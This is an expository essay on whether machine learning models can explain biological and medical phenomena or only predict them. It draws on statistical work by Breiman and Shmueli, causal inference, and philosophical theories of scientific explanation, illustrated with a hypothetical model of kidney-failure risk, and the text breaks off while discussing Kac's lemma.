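# Whether machine learning can explain complex biological and medical systems or only predict them

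## Predictive and explanatory models in biology and medicine

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Biologists use it to predict the shape of a protein or how a cell will react to a drug, and hospitals use it to estimate which patients will get worse. Many of these predictions are good, but it is a separate question whether they help explain why the cell reacts or why the patient gets worse. Statisticians were arguing about that question well before the current models existed.

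In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) collected 4.9 million publications that mention at least one of 255 machine learning techniques. They found that predictive methods are displacing interpretable ones in the health and social sciences. Their classification is coarse because they always count logistic regression as an interpretive tool, although many clinical risk scores, which are meant to predict, are logistic regressions.

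### Training and testing a model

Most of the models discussed here are supervised, meaning they learn from cases with recorded outcomes. Each case has inputs, X (such as a patient's age, blood results, or a scan), and an outcome, Y (such as whether the patient was alive a year later). Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. A model with enough parameters can match its training cases almost perfectly by fitting chance patterns and measurement errors, and then do badly on new patients. Statisticians call this overfitting. To guard against it, researchers usually train the model on part of the data and measure its error only on the rest, the test set.

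*Statistical Modeling*, by the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), describes two projects from his years as a consultant. In the mid-1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a quick way to detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments the compound breaks into. Breiman randomly split 30,000 compounds of known structure into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a branching series of yes-or-no questions, reached 95% accuracy both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. The other project, to forecast ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, used five years of readings for training and the next two for testing. It raised too many false alarms, and Breiman considered it a failure.

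Accuracy alone can make a model look better than it is. In a set of 155 hepatitis patients that Breiman analysed, 32 had died, so a rule that predicts survival for everybody is wrong only 20.6% of the time. Medical researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, a model that doubles everyone's true risk does as well as one that gets the risks right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends also reporting calibration (whether, for example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event) and a measure of whether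 using the model would improve decisions.

All these scores rest on Breiman's stated assumption that the cases come independently from one unknown distribution. Distribution shift occurs when this assumption fails in use, for example because a new hospital has older patients or different scanners, or because a new treatment has come in since training. A test set from the original hospital cannot be used to detect the shift, because it has the same kinds of patients and scanners as the training set. In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox objected that much prediction concerns conditions quite different from those behind the data. One of his examples was predicting how a 10% cut in the medical use of X-rays would affect cancer rates in the United States.

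### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Cox's X-ray example is a question about the result of an action. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) places such questions under counterfactual prediction, separate from description and prediction. Description summarises data, such as the share of people in a health database who have diabetes. Prediction maps inputs to outcomes, as when a model uses measurements at admission to identify intensive care patients likely to die within a week. Counterfactual prediction, which includes estimating the effect of an action, concerns a world that differs from the recorded one. An example is estimating how many people would have died if everybody had been screened for colorectal cancer, and how many if nobody had.

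Predicting an outcome is different from predicting the effect of an intervention. Smokers often have yellow fingers, so people with yellow fingers get lung cancer more often than others, and finger colour helps a model predict the disease. But removing the stain would not reduce the risk of cancer. A lecture slide titled *What is "Cause" Anyway?* compares the two questions. In the usual notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of cancer among people who happen to have the stain, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of cancer if someone intervened and gave everybody the stain. The two probabilities differ because smoking is a confounder, a common cause of the stain and the cancer.

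Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, treat an intervention as surgery on a diagram of causes. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, then delete every arrow that points into X, because X no longer depends on its usual causes. If Z stands for smoking, and smoking is the only confounder, the probability after surgery follows from ordinary records by the adjustment formula:

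P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z

To estimate the stain's effect, researchers can compare stained with unstained people separately among smokers and non-smokers, then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. If the stain makes no difference within either group, the average is the same with or without it, and the effect is zero.

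Confounding can also reverse the sign of an effect. In a textbook example from Pearl and colleagues, 350 of 700 patients take a drug, and 78% of them recover, compared with 83% of those who do not take it. Yet both men (93% against 87%) and women (73% against 69%) recover more often with the drug. The overall rate is lower among the takers because most of them are women, who recover less often with or without it. Adjusting for sex gives 83.2% recovery if everyone took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did. A predictive model given only the drug record would correctly predict a lower chance of recovery for the takers.

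Analysts need knowledge from outside the data to decide which variables to adjust for. Among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked in pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not. An automatic procedure that adjusts for everything associated with infant death might therefore make smoking appear beneficial for small babies. Hernán and colleagues explain that smoking itself lowers birth weight, so birth weight is not a confounder and adjusting for it creates a bias. They therefore hold that no algorithm can measure the accuracy of a causal estimate from observational data, whereas a test set does measure the accuracy of a prediction. Randomised trials avoid most of this problem. When chance alone decides who gets the treatment, no arrow points into X, and P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X).

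Medical researchers often confuse prediction and causal inference. Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, examined 40 cohort studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis and found that 32 (80%) mixed the two to some degree. Of the 30 studies with a predictive question or method, 19 proposed changing one of the predictors. The sample included only tuberculosis studies that considered patients' HIV status, so the 80% figure may not hold for the rest of medicine.

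A sound estimate of an effect may not explain it. For example, a trial can establish that a drug lowers mortality while nobody knows how the drug works. Hernán and colleagues make this point to argue against calling causal inference "explanation".

### Mechanistic models and weak theory

Explaining how a treatment works means describing its mechanism, which is the set of parts and activities organised to produce its effect. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic Models to AI Synergy*, define a mechanistic model as one whose variables, parameters and equations represent hypothesised biological entities and processes. A purely data-driven model learns a statistical mapping, and its components need not represent such entities or processes.

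Epidemic models show the difference between explaining and predicting. A simple one divides a population of N people into S who can catch a disease, I who are infectious, and the rest, who have recovered. New infections per day are βSI/N and recoveries per day are γI, where β is the rate at which an infectious person passes the disease on in a fully susceptible population and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover. Researchers can estimate the effect of halving all contacts by halving β and running the equations again. A neural network trained on past case counts might forecast next week's cases better, but it doesn't have to contain anything that corresponds to β.

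A mechanistic model can explain a system only as well as its equations describe it. Breiman warned that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. *The rise of scientific machine learning*, a review of mechanistic modelling and machine learning in systems biology, also describes mechanistic models as hard to scale up to many variables because of the computing time and the number of parameters to estimate. Huang and colleagues argue that a patient's response to cancer treatment calls for both kinds of model, because it depends on general principles of tumour growth and on patterns particular to that patient's molecular data.

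Biology and medicine rely on data-driven models partly because much of both fields has weak theory, meaning few general laws for calculating new cases. By contrast, astronomers can use Newton's laws to calculate the orbit of a planet nobody has tracked before, given the masses, positions and velocities in its solar system. The same few equations also explain the orbit and can be used to calculate what it would be if the planet moved faster.

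Hernán and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a program that has the rules of the board game Go can compute what would follow from any move, so the distinction between predicting and intervening does not matter there in practice. No comparable set of known rules exists for a patient with kidney disease who takes epoetin, a drug that raises the production of red blood cells. Molecular, cellular, individual, social and environmental factors all influence how the dose affects the patient's risk of death, and they wrote that nobody understood how these factors fit together. Even known laws do not guarantee a forecast. They gave the example of a Chinese space station that was subject to familiar physics, yet nobody could predict when and where it would fall while it was still in orbit.

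### Breiman's two cultures and Shmueli's two aims

In statistics the contrast goes back mainly to Breiman's 2001 paper. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outcomes, and described two cultures of people who study it. Data modellers assume a particular form for the inside of the box, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, then estimate the weights and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second, though Brad Efron, a statistician at Stanford, replied that the second culture's share was much larger there. Breiman complained that data modellers seldom checked their models against new cases.

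In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures," Leo Breiman still wanted to explain how nature connects inputs to outcomes, and he thought models that predicted better gave more reliable information about it. On a hepatitis dataset, logistic regression had an error of 17.4%. A random forest, which is a large set of partly random decision trees that vote, reduced the error to 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled the values of one variable at a time and recorded how much the forest's error rose. Two closely correlated variables stood out, and the logistic regression had missed both.

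Scrambling a variable's values and measuring the rise in a model's error shows how much the model relies on that variable for prediction. This is useful, but a doctor would also want to know whether the variable causes the disease. Scrambling finger colour in a lung cancer model would raise its error too, because smoking both stains the fingers and causes lung cancer. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, remarked in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that the word "cause" did not appear explicitly in Breiman's paper.

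*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling as using them to predict new observations. An explanatory modeller wants the fitted function to match the true causal one, whereas a predictive modeller will accept a false function if it predicts better.

Sometimes it does. Imagine drawing a fresh sample of patients many times over and refitting the model each time. The expected squared error on a new patient then has three parts:

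expected error = noise + bias² + variance

A model's expected prediction error comes from noise, bias and variance. Noise is the variation that would remain even if the true function were known. Bias is the difference between the truth and the average of the model's fits to different samples, and variance is how much those fits scatter around their average. Leaving a real cause out of a model adds bias, but it also lowers variance because there is one fewer parameter to estimate from limited data. The drop in variance can reduce error by more than the added bias increases it, so the model without the cause can predict more accurately.

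Shmueli cites the exact condition for linear models. A smaller model that omits one cause predicts better than the true model when the noise variance exceeds the square of that cause's true effect multiplied by the sum of squares of the variation it does not share with the other inputs. In an invented example, blood pressure depends on two uncorrelated factors, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units (a variance of 100), and one standard deviation of the second factor adds 1 unit. With 50 patients, the product is 50, which is less than the noise variance, so the smaller model predicts better. With 200 patients, the product is 200, and the true model predicts better. If the two factors have a correlation of 0.9, the second shares all but 19% of its variation with the first, and the smaller model predicts better until the sample passes 500 patients.

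A better score on a test set is weak evidence that a model is closer to the truth, at least when data are scarce and noisy. Larger samples reduce this problem, but they don't remove confounding. Yellow fingers would still predict lung cancer in the records of ten million people, because smoking causes both.

Shmueli concludes that explanatory power and predictive accuracy are separate dimensions, and that any model has some amount of each. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly described the planets as circling the Earth, but navigators still found it useful.

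### Three ways a model can bear on explanation

An explanation here means an account of why an outcome occurs, usually one that names its causes or the mechanism behind it, though philosophers dispute the details. Explanatory understanding is a person's grasp of such an account, shown by the ability to say what would happen if things were different. *Mechanistic models versus machine learning* (2018) asks why anyone should study the mechanisms of a disease when a machine can predict its outcome directly. The example of the yellow fingers gives part of the answer, since a doctor who wants to change the outcome needs more than the prediction. It does not show how much a predictive model can help in finding out what else the doctor needs to know.

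A model may predict well and contribute nothing to an explanation. It may also help people find an explanation that they then establish by other means. Shmueli thinks predictive models are pivotal in opening avenues for causal theory in fields such as bioinformatics, which have plenty of data but little theory. Or the model may itself contain an explanation, either written out, as in the epidemic equations, or implicit in its parameters, from which someone would have to extract it. A test set can establish that a model predicts. Showing that it led to an explanation takes an experiment on the cells or the patients, and showing that it contains one requires reading the mechanism out of the model and then checking that the living system works the same way.

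## How philosophers separate explanation from prediction

Checking whether a model contains or has led to an explanation requires knowing what counts as one. Philosophers of science have argued about this since 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event and predicting it use the same reasoning. Most later accounts began as attempts to repair or replace that proposal.

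### Explanation as deduction from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with the example of a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column first drops, then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knows the laws of heat and that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury can deduce the drop and the rise.

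Hempel and Oppenheim took this as the pattern for explanation in general. Philosophers now call it the deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means relating to laws), and it has four conditions. A description of the event must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one general law, and the deduction must fail without it. The premises must be testable by experiment or observation. They must also be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises, but then an account could be a correct explanation for decades and stop being one when new evidence came in. They preferred to say that such an account had never been correct.

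None of these conditions depends on when the event happens. The same deduction explains the mercury's rise if it has already happened and predicts it if nobody has dipped the thermometer yet. Hempel and Oppenheim called the difference between explanation and prediction pragmatic, and added that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. By that standard, "the car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" is only part of an explanation.

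Much of medicine involves probabilities, which strict deduction cannot handle. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel therefore also allowed explanations that make an event highly probable instead of certain. On this account, taking penicillin helps explain a patient's recovery from a streptococcal infection if the drug cures most such infections, but not if it cures only a third of them.

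### Where explanation and prediction come apart

A sharp fall in a barometer reading is good evidence that a storm is coming. Someone who treats "when the barometer falls sharply, a storm follows" as a law can deduce the storm from the reading, but the reading does not explain the storm. Low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, just as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer.

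A flagpole illustrates a different problem. The length of its shadow is its height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees. The height, the angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain the shadow. But anyone who measures the shadow can use the same law to deduce that the pole is 10 metres tall. Both deductions meet all four conditions, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

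The philosopher Wesley Salmon added a case in which the law is true but irrelevant. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he fails to become pregnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* quotes Salmon as saying that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

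Hempel discussed a similar case from medicine. Small white spots inside the cheeks, called Koplik spots, appear early in measles, so a doctor who sees them can predict the rash. Hempel admitted that most people would not accept the spots as an explanation of the rash, and by 1965 he treated it as an open question whether every good prediction could also serve as an explanation. He also suspected that the supposed law linking the spots to the disease might be false, because injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce spots without the full disease. He was already reasoning about the effect of an intervention, although his account of explanation did not include interventions.

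He continued to defend the converse, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Michael Scriven attacked this in 1959 with the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain. Paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only a minority of them. A doctor who knows that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that the patient will not develop paresis. If the patient develops it anyway, the doctor will explain it by the syphilis.

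Hempel replied that syphilis does not explain the paresis, because paresis rarely follows it. He compared this to the Irish sweepstakes, where only people who buy a ticket can win, but buying a ticket does not explain why somebody won. His reply is a fair answer if we ask why one syphilitic patient developed paresis when another did not, but a poor one if we ask why he has paresis when his brother, who never caught syphilis, does not. Doctors often ask the second kind of question. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but few doctors would conclude that smoking does not explain the cancers of those who do.

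Scriven also doubted that explanations need laws. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon recounts Scriven's view with the example of a car radiator that burst because someone left the car out without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F. For Scriven, that is the whole explanation, and the law that water expands when it freezes is needed only to justify it if somebody objects. Hempel thought the law was part of the explanation and that people leave it out because it is obvious. In biology, the relevant law often isn't obvious, and there may be no strict law at all. If explanations need laws, a field with weak theory can explain very little.

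### Salmon's causal account

Salmon first looked for the missing requirement in statistics. In his 1971 statistical relevance account, explaining why a patient recovered quickly from a streptococcal infection requires the overall probability of quick recovery among patients with the infection, a division of those patients into groups with different probabilities, and the group this patient belongs to. The division must continue until no further factor would split a group into parts with different probabilities. If penicillin helps only against non-resistant strains and nothing else affects quick recovery, there are two groups, treated patients with a non-resistant strain and everyone else.

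On Salmon's account, an explanation doesn't have to make the outcome highly probable, so syphilis can help explain paresis by raising its probability from zero to something small. John Jones's pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because men have the same chance of becoming pregnant whether or not they take them. Salmon accepted, though many people find it odd, that the same facts explain a patient's recovery if he recovers and his failure to recover if he doesn't.

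The barometer seems to drop out too. Once the air pressure is known, the reading adds no information about the storm:

P(storm | pressure, barometer) = P(storm | pressure)

The same equation would hold if the barometer controlled the air pressure and the pressure then caused the storm. Woodward uses this example in *Explanation* to show that very different causal arrangements can produce the same pattern of probabilities. A complete table of who recovers under which conditions therefore does not establish which of those conditions cause recovery.

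In 1984 Salmon proposed a new account of explanation, in which explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that led up to it, along with those that make it up. A process is causal if it can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels along with the ball, whereas a dent in the edge of a moving shadow disappears as soon as the object that made it is gone. Two causal processes interact when they meet and both remain changed afterward, as when two cars collide.

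This account makes explanation run from cause to effect, but it does not show which features of a process matter. A cue ball passes both momentum and a smear of chalk to the next ball, and only the momentum explains where that ball goes. John Jones's pills dissolve, enter his blood and break down in his liver, all by genuine causal processes, but they are irrelevant to his not being pregnant. The account also works poorly for large systems. Nobody can trace the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of gas, and a list of their paths would not show that countless other paths would have led to the same pressure. In 1997 Salmon conceded that an explanation needs both the statistics and the processes, but he did not work out how to combine them.

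### What would happen under an intervention

James Woodward starts from the idea that people look for causes because they want to change things. In *Law and Explanation in Biology*, Woodward (2001) defines an intervention on X with respect to Y as a process that changes X and can change Y only through X. The process also must not be correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie between X and Y. Turning a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the reading with respect to the storm, but lowering the air pressure is not, because pressure affects the storm without going through the reading.

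The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out what an explanation of an outcome E then needs:

1. a true generalisation E = f(C) that continues to hold under at least some interventions on C;
2. the actual value of C, from which the actual value of E follows;
3. correct answers from the same generalisation about what E would be if C took other values.

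The last condition requires answers to what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Those answers show why the flagpole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. If someone saws the pole down to 8 metres, the shadow shrinks to 8 metres. If someone shortens the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip, the pole stays the same height, so a formula that calculates the pole's height from the shadow's length gives the wrong answer.

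A generalisation is invariant if it still holds under interventions, and invariance comes in degrees. The force of a spring grows in proportion to how far it is stretched, until the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravity holds over a far wider range, but it also fails where the effects of general relativity become large. Woodward argues that biology needs invariance but can do without laws. His main example is Mendel's rule that each of an organism's two copies of a gene goes into half of its eggs or sperm. The rule has exceptions, since some genes end up in more than half, but it can still support an explanation.

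Suppose a gene has two forms, A and a, with frequencies p and q, and animals with two copies of a leave fewer offspring than the others by a fraction w. From Mendel's rule and random mating it follows that in one generation the frequency of a changes by

Δq = −wpq² / (1 − wq²)

If both forms start at a frequency of 0.5 and w is 0.2, the frequency of a falls to about 0.474. If w were 0.4, it would fall to about 0.444. In Woodward's view, the derivation explains why a is disappearing because a biologist can use it to work out the result for any starting frequencies and any disadvantage.

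The history of scurvy shows why the range matters. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) recount how the naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure the disease, and the British navy began giving sailors a daily ration in the 1790s. The remedy then failed, on and off, for more than a century. Suppliers boiled the juice or stored it in copper, and the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Lind's claim about the intervention was true, but nobody knew under what conditions it held. Once chemists had identified vitamin C in the early 1930s, they could explain the failures, and also why guinea pigs get scurvy while most animals do not. Manufacturers could also make the vitamin cheaply without lemons.

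Woodward's conditions are fairly easy to meet. A randomised trial that finds a drug lowers mortality gives a true generalisation about an intervention, so it explains, at least shallowly, why fewer treated patients died. Hernán and colleagues would not call that an explanation, and most philosophers who write about mechanisms agree.

### Parts, activities and the demand for detail

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published the best-known definition of a mechanism, which describes it as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. On their account, an explanation names the mechanism's parts, describes what each one does, and gives their locations and the order in which they act. When a nerve cell fires, for example, its voltage rises a little, channels in its membrane open, and sodium ions rush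 in and push the voltage up further. Then the sodium channels shut, other channels let potassium ions out, and the voltage falls back.

Philosophers disagree about how much of a mechanism an explanation must describe, and their test case is the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The equations very accurately predicted the shape and speed of the signal in a squid's nerve. In them, how easily potassium crosses the membrane depends on a quantity n raised to the fourth power, which could represent four particles that must all be in place before a gate opens. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the equations' success was not evidence for this picture. Craver calls their model a mechanism sketch because it relied on channels opening and closing but didn't describe the molecules that open and close them. The equations already explain a good deal by Woodward's conditions,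 because they correctly describe how the signal changes when an experimenter changes the voltage or the amount of sodium outside the cell.

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned the mechanistic view into a requirement for explanatory models. A model's variables must correspond to the parts, activities, properties or organisation of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. They applied this requirement to an equation for finger movements. When people wag their index fingers in opposite directions and speed up, both fingers suddenly start moving in step, and the equation predicts this switch. Its main variable is the timing of one finger relative to the other, and none of its terms represents anything in the brain or muscles. Kaplan and Craver concluded that the equation describes the switch but doesn't explain it.

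Critics object that this makes every explanation better the more detail it has. Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they want only the relevant details, so the dispute is now about which details are relevant. To decide, Michael Strevens would take the full physical account of how a rock broke a window and remove or weaken every premise that the breaking does not depend on. He would drop the rock's exact path, because a slightly different path would also have broken the window. The remaining premises explain why the window broke. Explaining why it broke into precisely these pieces requires putting much of the detail back.

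### Unification and minimal models

Philip Kitcher held that we explain facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns of argument. One such pattern is "organisms with two copies of a certain gene develop a certain trait." Geneticists can fill it in with the sickling gene and sickle cell anaemia, or with other genes and the diseases they cause. A derivation explains if its pattern belongs to the set that covers the most facts with the fewest and most restrictive patterns.

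Kitcher thought unification could show, without mentioning causes, why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. People already derive the sizes of things from how they came into being and what has happened to them since. Deriving sizes from shadows would add another pattern of argument but no new conclusions, and it could not replace the existing pattern because many things cast no useful shadow. But Newton's mechanics lets an astronomer derive the planets' present positions from their future ones as economically as the reverse, and hardly anyone thinks that next year's position of Mars explains this year's. Unification is attractive as a mark of a good explanation, but it doesn't seem able to replace causes.

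Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue in a 2014 paper on minimal models that a model need not resemble its target in detail to explain it. Liquids turning to gas and magnets losing their magnetism follow the same mathematics near their critical points, though they are made of very different materials. Physicists use a method called renormalisation to average out the small-scale detail step by step. This explains the shared behaviour by showing that almost none of that detail affects it.

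Their biological example is R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species produce about as many sons as daughters. If males are scarce, each male has more offspring on average than each female, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren, and the shortage shrinks. The argument holds whether chromosomes or something else determines an animal's sex, and adding the biochemistry would not improve it. Marc Lange objects that such a model must still share the features that matter with the real system. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement with the mechanists. A minimal model may still explain a system when most of the model's parts correspond to nothing in it, provided that someone has shown that the missing details make no difference.

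### What it takes to understand

An explanation helps only people who can follow it. Hempel left comprehensibility to psychology because it varies from person to person, but Henk de Regt, in a 2017 book, argues that it is part of science. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence and rests on a theory they find intelligible, even if the theory is not true. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a swarm of molecules can tell that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

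Strevens holds that a person understands why something happens by grasping a correct explanation of it, and that there is no understanding without explanation. Peter Lipton rejected the second claim, and one of his examples was Galileo's thought experiment about a heavy stone and a light one. If heavier stones fell faster, tying the two together should make them fall faster than the heavy stone alone, since the pair weighs more, and also slower, since the light stone would hold the heavy one back. Someone who follows this argument sees that weight cannot affect how fast things fall, but learns nothing about what causes them to fall. Finnur Dellsén goes further and says a person understands a phenomenon if they grasp what it depends on, what depends on it, and where there is no dependence.

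This dispute matters less than it might seem. Even if Lipton is right, the thinker in his example has learned that things must fall at the same rate but still could not say why they fall. A doctor choosing a treatment wants to know what the disease depends on, and both Strevens and Dellsén would accept that knowledge as understanding.

Feeling that one understands something is not a reliable sign that one does. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices worked. Most people lowered their ratings after trying. An account can produce a feeling of understanding just by being vivid or familiar.

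An explanation can be vivid and consistent with the evidence but still wrong. Around 1900, some doctors believed that poisons in badly preserved meat caused scurvy. Their theory correctly predicted that crews who ate fresh meat would stay healthy, but the real reason was that fresh meat contains some vitamin C. Philosophers call such an account a how-possibly explanation, after William Dray's work on history in the 1950s, because it describes something that could produce the phenomenon, without evidence that it does. A how-actually explanation describes what really produces it. Fitting the known cases is not enough to show that an explanation is of the second kind, since different mechanisms often fit the same data. Heather Douglas proposed in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that scientists should judge an explanation by the new, testable predictions it generates. The poison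 theory fails this test because it predicted that sailors who ate clean food would avoid scurvy even without fresh food, and such sailors still got the disease.

### Six tests and a model of kidney failure

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, observe that philosophers have not agreed on a single account of explanation. The accounts still yield questions that one can put to any model:

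1. Given the inputs, was the outcome to be expected? (Hempel)
2. If someone intervened on an input, would the outcome change as the model implies, and over what range? (Woodward)
3. Do the model's parts and their connections correspond to those of the mechanism? (Kaplan and Craver)
4. Does the same pattern cover other phenomena, or has anyone shown that the missing details do not matter? (Kitcher; Batterman and Rice)
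5. Is there evidence that the real system works this way, beyond the fit to the data?
6. Can a person use the model to work out what would happen if things were different? (de Regt)

A hypothetical machine learning model uses six blood results, including creatinine and average blood sugar, to estimate a patient's risk of kidney failure within five years. Its developers trained it on the records of 50,000 patients. On patients outside the training data, it reaches an AUROC of 0.9, and its risk estimates are well calibrated.

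A model that predicts kidney failure from six blood results can partly meet Hempel's standard for explanation. If it gave a patient a 90% risk and her kidneys failed, the failure was to be expected, as Hempel required. He also required a law, and "most people with these blood results lose their kidneys within five years" may not qualify, because it may stop being true when a better drug arrives. If another patient's kidneys fail after the model gave him a 30% risk, the model has not explained the failure by Hempel's standard. Salmon's statistical account allows explanations of unlikely events, but it requires every relevant factor, and six blood results leave out inherited diseases and many other factors.

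Creatinine fails the intervention test. Muscles make it as waste and the kidneys remove it, so it builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing. A patient who loses muscle during a long illness makes less creatinine, and the model's estimate of her risk drops although her kidneys are no healthier. Creatinine is useful for prediction because it responds to kidney function, as the barometer responds to air pressure. Blood sugar is different, since trials have shown that lowering it slows kidney damage in people with diabetes. But the model may still give blood sugar little weight, because high blood sugar damages the kidneys, the damage raises creatinine, and the model already has creatinine as an input. Someone who used the model to estimate the benefit of lowering blood sugar could then badly underestimate it.

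None of the model's six inputs represents a part of the kidney. If the model is a neural network, some quantity inside it might track one, but finding that out would take evidence linking the model to real kidneys. Emily Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". The model also covers only one outcome, whereas an account that starts from the loss of nephrons, the kidney's tiny filtering units, can also explain why these patients become anaemic and why potassium builds up in their blood.

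A simpler version of the model might pass the last test. If it just added up the six results with fixed weights, a doctor could tell without a calculator that a higher creatinine level raises the predicted risk. She would then understand the model and might feel that she understood the disease. But her correct answers would be about the model's output, and she could easily be wrong about what would happen to the patient if the creatinine came down.

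The accounts disagree more about a second invented model. It has a single variable for the number of working nephrons and a rule that when some are lost, the rest filter more, come under strain and scar sooner. Woodward could accept it as an explanation of why the decline continues, because removing part of a rat's kidneys does make the remainder scar. Craver would probably call it a sketch until someone added the cells and molecules that produce the scarring. Batterman and Rice might consider those details unnecessary if someone could show that the late decline runs the same course whether diabetes, high blood pressure or an infection destroyed the first nephrons. The nephron model would forecast less accurately than the blood model, but a doctor could use it to work out that a drug that lowers the pressure inside the surviving filters ought to slow the loss.

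## Why data alone may not cover a complex living system

The invented blood model of kidney failure used six results from each of 50,000 patients. Measuring more things in more people is an obvious way to improve it, and with enough records doctors could perhaps do without the nephron model. That depends on how many different conditions a patient can be in and how many of them the records include.

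### Anderson's claim and the reply

Chris Anderson (2008), then the editor in chief of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* that scientists with petabytes of data could stop looking for models, because "Correlation is enough." He cited Google, which ranked web pages by their incoming links without a theory of why one page was better than another. He thought biology could take the same approach, since the more biologists learned, the further they seemed to get from a model that could explain it.

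His main example was Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and the air and found thousands of unknown species. Venter knew almost nothing about how they looked or lived, and had only DNA sequences unlike any in the database. But he could count an unfamiliar sequence as a new species only because biologists already knew that organisms inherit their DNA and that species differ in it. The result was also a description that left open what these organisms do and why.

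Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016) argue in *Big data need big theory too* that biological data are tiny compared with the complexity of living systems. They estimate that describing a human body at around atomic resolution would take about 10³² bits, or about 10¹⁶ petabytes, though they add that much of this information is redundant.

They also hold that machine learning only fits curves to existing data. A fitted curve may interpolate well, giving good answers between known cases, but they deny that it can extrapolate beyond those cases. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, overestimated a peak after earlier successes. Even interpolation can fail if the outcome changes abruptly. Measuring the height of a golf course at random points will probably miss all the holes, and data on drug molecules can miss abrupt changes in the same way, because a tiny change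 to a molecule can greatly alter its potency.

They propose using theory to decide what to measure. Physicists needed petabytes of data to find the Higgs boson, but theory had predicted the particle and guided the search. Dougherty has applied a similar idea to networks of genes that regulate one another, ranking possible experiments by how much each would reduce the uncertainty that matters for designing a drug.

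Coveney and colleagues say that predicting a patient's reaction to a drug from the average reaction of a thousand others is like predicting the weather on a given date by averaging past weather on that date. This is a little unfair to machine learning, because a good model gives more weight to patients who resemble the new one. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether the records contain any patients who are similar enough.

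### How long it takes to find a match

*The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) describes the simplest method of predicting from data alone, the method of analogues, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried on the atmosphere in the 1960s. A forecaster has a record of M past states of a system, each listing the values of all its variables. She looks for a past state within a small distance ε of today's and predicts that whatever followed it will happen again.

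The match is never perfect, so the forecast gets worse with time. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference grows exponentially, which limits how far ahead a match is useful. But Cecconi and colleagues show that finding a match in the first place is usually the harder problem.

A result called Kac's lemma gives the average wait. It applies to systems that, over a long enough time, spend a share of their time in each region of their state space equal to that region's probability. If P is the probability of a region, then

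mean return time = 1 / P

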